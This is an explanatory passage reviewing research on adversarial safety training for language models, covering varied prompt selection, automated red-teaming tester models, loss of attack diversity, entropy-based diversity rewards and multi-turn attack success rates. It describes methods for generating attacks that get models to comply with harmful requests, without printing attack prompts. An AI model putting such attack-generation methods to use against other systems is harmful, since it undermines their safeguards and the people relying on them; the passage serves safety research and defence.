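In safety training, adversarial inputs are mostly requests designed to make a model do something harmful. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that training on them generalizes poorly because a small, fixed dataset can't cover the diversity of natural language, so simple rewordings of the requests still succeed. If a developer can use only a few examples, it may help to choose ones that differ from each other.

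Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, tested this with 1,494 adversarial prompts from 32 papers. Prompts with very different wording often produced similar activity inside the language model Mistral 7B. The researchers then chose 50 to 100 prompts for training, either at random or by repeatedly adding the prompt that produced internal activity farthest from that of any prompt already chosen.

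The varied selection led to more refusals in all 12 comparisons, but the average gain was only about 23 refusals per 2,000 adversarial requests. The number of examples mattered more in this range. On one benchmark, refusals rose from 125 with 50 random prompts to 461 with 100 random prompts, and 100 varied prompts produced 498. These counts don't show whether the model refused more harmless requests.

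*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a stronger effect. Its method disturbs the model's internal activity and trains it to refuse harmful requests anyway. A small but varied set of disturbances kept the benefit of the full set, while using only one disturbance in each round left the model more vulnerable. The disturbances may not match anything a user could type, so this is only indirect evidence about written examples.

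### Automated testers that repeat themselves

Developers increasingly train a model to search for another model's failures, a form of *red teaming*, or testing a system by attacking it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tester, which OpenAI used to help train GPT-5.6. The paper argues that existing adversarial datasets are so small that models overfit to the patterns in them. The tester trains against many targets at once, which is meant to keep it from relying on one target's quirks. In the refund table, this changes where the failures are, but the attempts still come from one tester.

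An automated tester rewarded for each success has the same incentive as a crowdworker with a bonus. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tester trained against a fixed target settled on a few themes, whatever harmful request it started from. When the target learned at the same time, the tester's attempts were 17.8 percent more varied in meaning. This agrees with the 2021 results from human authors.

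Even an updated target doesn't fully prevent repetition. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a tester for 12 rounds against a target that also learned in each round. At intervals, the tester made eight attempts at each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava measured how much the eight differed in meaning. After 12 rounds, the attempts in three runs were only 61 to 63 percent as varied as at the start. The share of first attempts that succeeded against the original target rose from at most 4 percent to between 58 and 85 percent, and the share of near-copies rose from less than 5 percent to between 13 and 21 percent.

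The attempts had grown longer, and longer texts tend to score as more alike. Comparing attempts of similar length raises the share of variety kept to between 68 and 72 percent. In two of the runs, variety increased at first, so a short test could have missed the decline. Tava didn't run a comparison with a fixed target, so these results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, and an updated target may slow the narrowing without stopping it. Training was also ended after the results had been checked, which may make the decline seem more certain than it is.

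Developers can reward a tester model directly for variety. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a reward for attempts that differ from a reference set. With this reward, the tester did slightly worse on familiar kinds of request and better on unfamiliar ones. But with some settings, training collapsed and the tester rarely succeeded.

A reward for different wording can also encourage mere rephrasing. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, therefore reward the tester for using different strategies. They divide attempts into 12 kinds of risk and 10 styles, which gives a grid of 120 cells. If *p*ᵢ is the share of past successes in cell *i*, the entropy

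*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

is highest when all cells are equally full. The bonus for an attempt is the increase in *H* it would cause, divided by the largest increase that any cell could give. An attempt in the emptiest cell earns the full bonus, and one in a crowded cell earns nothing. Failed attempts earn half, so the tester has some reason to explore areas where the target is currently strong.

Late in training, this tester reached 88 percent of the cells, compared with 46 percent for MAGIC, an earlier method without the bonus. The gain in evenness was much smaller. Entropy was 3.46 for the new tester and 3.38 for MAGIC, equivalent to using about 32 and 29 cells equally often. So the new tester visited almost twice as many cells, but many of them only rarely. The comparison also somewhat favors the new tester, because it declared the cell for each of its own attempts, while the researchers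 had to assign MAGIC's attempts to cells afterwards.

Models trained against the new tester resisted unfamiliar automated testers better. The success rate of attacks was 4 to 11 percentage points lower on average than for models trained with MAGIC, depending on the base model. Variety may not deserve all the credit, because Yu and colleagues also repeated old attacks in training so that the target wouldn't forget how to handle them. They estimate how dangerous an old attack still is as

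(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*),

where *s* and *f* are its past successes and failures, with older results counting less. They drop an attack only when the estimate falls below 0.45 after more than two trials. An attack with one success and one failure has an estimate of 0.5 and stays, so a single lucky refusal doesn't remove it.

Any measurement of this kind also depends on the grid. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that its tester for AI agents kept reaching new combinations of risk and strategy as it generated more samples. That is a good sign, but the running total of combinations can't fall even if most new samples are repeats, and it doesn't include kinds of attack that are missing from the grid.

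Yu and colleagues tested one such kind, attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, because their grid describes only single messages. They tried ten strategies for each harmful request. At least one strategy succeeded for 94.9 percent of the requests against the original Qwen2.5 7B, 85.4 percent after training with MAGIC, and 79.1 percent after training with the more varied tester.
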